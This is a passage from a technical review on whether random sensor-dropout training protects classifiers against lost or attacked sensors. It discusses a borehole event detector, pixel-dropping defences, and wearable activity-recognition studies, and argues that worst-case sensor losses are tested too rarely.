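With four channels lost, dropout recovered nearly all of CEPHALON's performance. Two simpler networks did slightly better, so the redundant pathways weren't needed to handle the loss. Kurosawa concludes that robustness to lost sensors comes from the training and is available to any model. That is plausible, but the table contains only one network trained both with and without dropout.

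Sensor dropout also helped CEPHALON against noise, which some jammers produce. When the noise was about three times as strong as the signal, CEPHALON's AUC was 0.899 with dropout and 0.603 without it. The two convolutional networks were trained with the same dropout and still fell to chance level, so dropout was not enough by itself.

The study is a single-author preprint, and its clean scores are too close to the maximum to show whether dropout hurts performance on normal inputs. A detector that scores 1.000 with and without dropout may have lost nothing, or the task may be too easy to show a loss. Kurosawa acknowledges that the task is easy on clean data. AUC also doesn't depend on the alarm threshold. If losing channels lowers every score by the same amount, the AUC stays the same, but a detector with a fixed threshold misses more events.

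The scores with seven channels lost need particular caution. About 80% of the machine recordings in the test set contain an event, compared with about 39% of the earthquake recordings. If the overall AUC pools all the recordings, a detector that could only tell machine recordings from earthquake recordings would score about 0.70. The three simpler networks score close to that with one channel left. CEPHALON's training discourages it from telling the two sources apart, which may be why it scores lower.

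An attacker could disable all eight borehole channels with a single cut near the surface, because the channels are depth zones on one fibre.

### How often one particular loss comes up

Each score under sensor loss is an average over random sets of missing channels. Testing all 70 sets of four channels would have given the exact worst case for an attacker who disables the same four in every recording. The test set has 4,248 recordings, so this would have taken fewer than 300,000 predictions.

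A detector with an average AUC of 0.982 can still have a serious weakness. If one of the 70 sets reduced the detector to guessing and the other 69 gave an AUC of 0.989, the average would still be 0.982. Stahlhofen and colleagues' walking robots still had this kind of weakness after training on uniformly random sensor losses.

The arithmetic of dropout shows why such a weakness could survive training. The probability that four particular channels are off and the other four are on is

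$$0.2^4\times0.8^4\approx0.00066$$

or about 0.07% of training inputs. The training set has 19,966 recordings, so about 13 of them have that loss in each pass through the data. Worst-case training, by contrast, would use that loss on every recording for which it was the most harmful. Inputs with all eight channels make up 16.8% of dropout training, 256 times as many. If we compare only these two cases, dropout at 0.2 gives the attack the weight it would deserve if it affected about 0.4% of inputs. That is a reasonable weight for a developer who expects few attacks, but too low for one who expects the attacker to find the worst mask and keep using it.

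The network can still do well on a set of lost channels that is rare in training. All 70 sets are equally rare, and an average of 0.982 means most of them must score well. Learning to handle one loss evidently helps with others. The network may do poorly on a set that is unlike the rest, such as one that removes every channel near the source of the signal. Rarity is a more likely explanation for the poor scores with seven channels lost, because fewer than two recordings per pass have only one channel, whichever one it is.

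Raising the dropout probability to 0.5 would make each set of four missing channels about six times as common, but would reduce complete inputs from 16.8% of training inputs to 0.4%. A developer could instead keep a fixed share of complete inputs and divide the rest evenly among the 70 possible sets of four missing channels. An exact search for the worst four channels to lose would take 70 predictions per recording, and a greedy search would take 26.

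*Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (2026) describes a compromise for robot control that needs less computation. At each training step, the program uses the network's attention to pick a target modality, and at the next step it blanks that modality in some examples. The probability of blanking starts at zero, rises, and returns to zero, so that training ends on complete inputs. Attention only roughly indicates how much losing a modality would hurt performance, because a network may attend to a modality it could do without.

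### Dropping most of the picture on purpose

In *Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) randomly blanked up to 90% of an image's pixel values before classifying it, both in training and in operation. They were defending against an attacker who alters pixels instead of removing them and cannot know which pixels the classifier will use.

An ordinary network correctly classified 93.9% of complete CIFAR-10 images. A network trained and tested with 90% of the values missing correctly classified 81.1%, and one trained on deletion rates from 0 to 100% reached 83.0% on the same test. On German traffic signs, the loss in accuracy was only about 4%. A random tenth of the values still gives a coarse view of the whole scene.

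This defence lowers accuracy on normal images because the classifier discards most of its input even when nobody attacks. Higher deletion rates gave more protection against altered pixels but reduced accuracy further. The experiment also provides little evidence about a disabled camera region, because an attacker who can blank 90% of an image will cover the object and leave the background rather than delete pixels at random.

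### Sensors worn on the body

Devices that recognise activities such as walking or cycling often lose sensors because batteries run out or people take off their watches. Two recent studies trained otherwise similar models with and without simulated losses. Mohammadpour and Shaeri (2026), in *HeteroWear*, randomly removed whole sensor types, body locations and single channels while pretraining a network on data from other devices. Fan, Jindal and Atapour-Abarghouei (2026), in *Missingness-Conditioned Spatio-Temporal Fusion for Human Activity Recognition from Low-Quality Wearable Sensor Data*, simulated faults ranging from single missing samples to whole failed devices, and added noise. The scores are macro-F1.

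| Study | Complete inputs, without / with simulated losses | Degraded inputs, without / with simulated losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mohammadpour and Shaeri | 75.8 / 80.1 | 56.0 / 65.0 |
| Fan and colleagues | 92.74 / 93.70 | 88.17 / 91.67 |

In both studies, training on random sensor loss improved scores both when every sensor worked and when some were missing, so on these figures it would be worth using even if nobody attacked. The evidence from Mohammadpour and Shaeri is weaker because they report single training runs and this comparison uses a dataset of nine people.

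The second column again contains averages. Mohammadpour and Shaeri removed a random half of the channels. Fan and colleagues report a "worst" score, but it is the lowest across the fault types and severities they tried, not the result of a search for the most harmful sensors. Their main dataset has 19 devices on the body, so checking every single-device failure would have taken only 19 tests.

Other results from Fan and colleagues support mask-aware classifiers, which are told which readings are missing. Without that information, their network's score fell by only 0.33 points on complete inputs, but it fell from 91.57 to 83.19 when whole sensor types were missing.

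Other wearable studies show that the damage depends heavily on which sensor is lost. *LSM-2* (2025) describes a large model trained with random masking. Removing the accelerometer, the key sensor for recognising activities, cut the model's F1 score from 0.47 to 0.20. The earlier model, LSM-1, fell to 0.14. Random masking may therefore have helped, but an attacker who targets the accelerometer still does severe damage. A model trained specifically to work without the accelerometer would be needed to show how much of that damage better training could prevent.

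In *Disentangling Imperfect* (2024), a model trained on complete data was 60.1% accurate when specific sensors were missing throughout and 66.7% accurate when random readings were missing. Accuracy was lower with specific sensors missing, as expected, but randomly missing readings leave part of every sensor's signal intact, and the specific sensors weren't chosen to do the most harm.

Testing the worst case is easy when there are few devices. *Sensor-Specific Transformer (PatchTST) Ensembles with Test-Matched Augmentation* (2025) trains separate models for each sensor and averages their predictions. Losing any single device lowered macro-F1 by less than 0.9 points. This is a worst-case result for an attacker who can disable one device for the whole session.

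Kurniawan, Ohsita and colleagues (2023), in *Detection of Sensors Used for Adversarial Examples against Machine Learning Models*, trained a model with randomly excluded features, using data from people wearing sensors on the chest, wrist and ankle. They also tested the model with each device removed in turn. With all three devices, its average precision was 0.98 and its recall (the share of true cases it finds) was 0.99, compared with 0.98 for both in the original model. With any one device removed, average precision was at least 0.97 and recall stayed at 0.99.

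Some results were well below the averages. Without the ankle device, for example, only 71% of the model's reports of climbing stairs were correct. Recall was high partly because the model may name several activities at once, and its training penalised leaving out the right one 20 times as heavily as adding a wrong one. Kurniawan and colleagues did not test the original model with devices removed, so the gain from random exclusion is unknown.

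They wanted such a model for another purpose, finding devices whose readings an attacker had forged. The program classifies the input using all the devices, repeats this with each device left out in turn, and flags any device whose removal sharply changes the answer. It caught 92% of the compromised devices in successful attacks, and 72% of the devices it flagged were compromised. The same model can then classify the activity without the flagged device.
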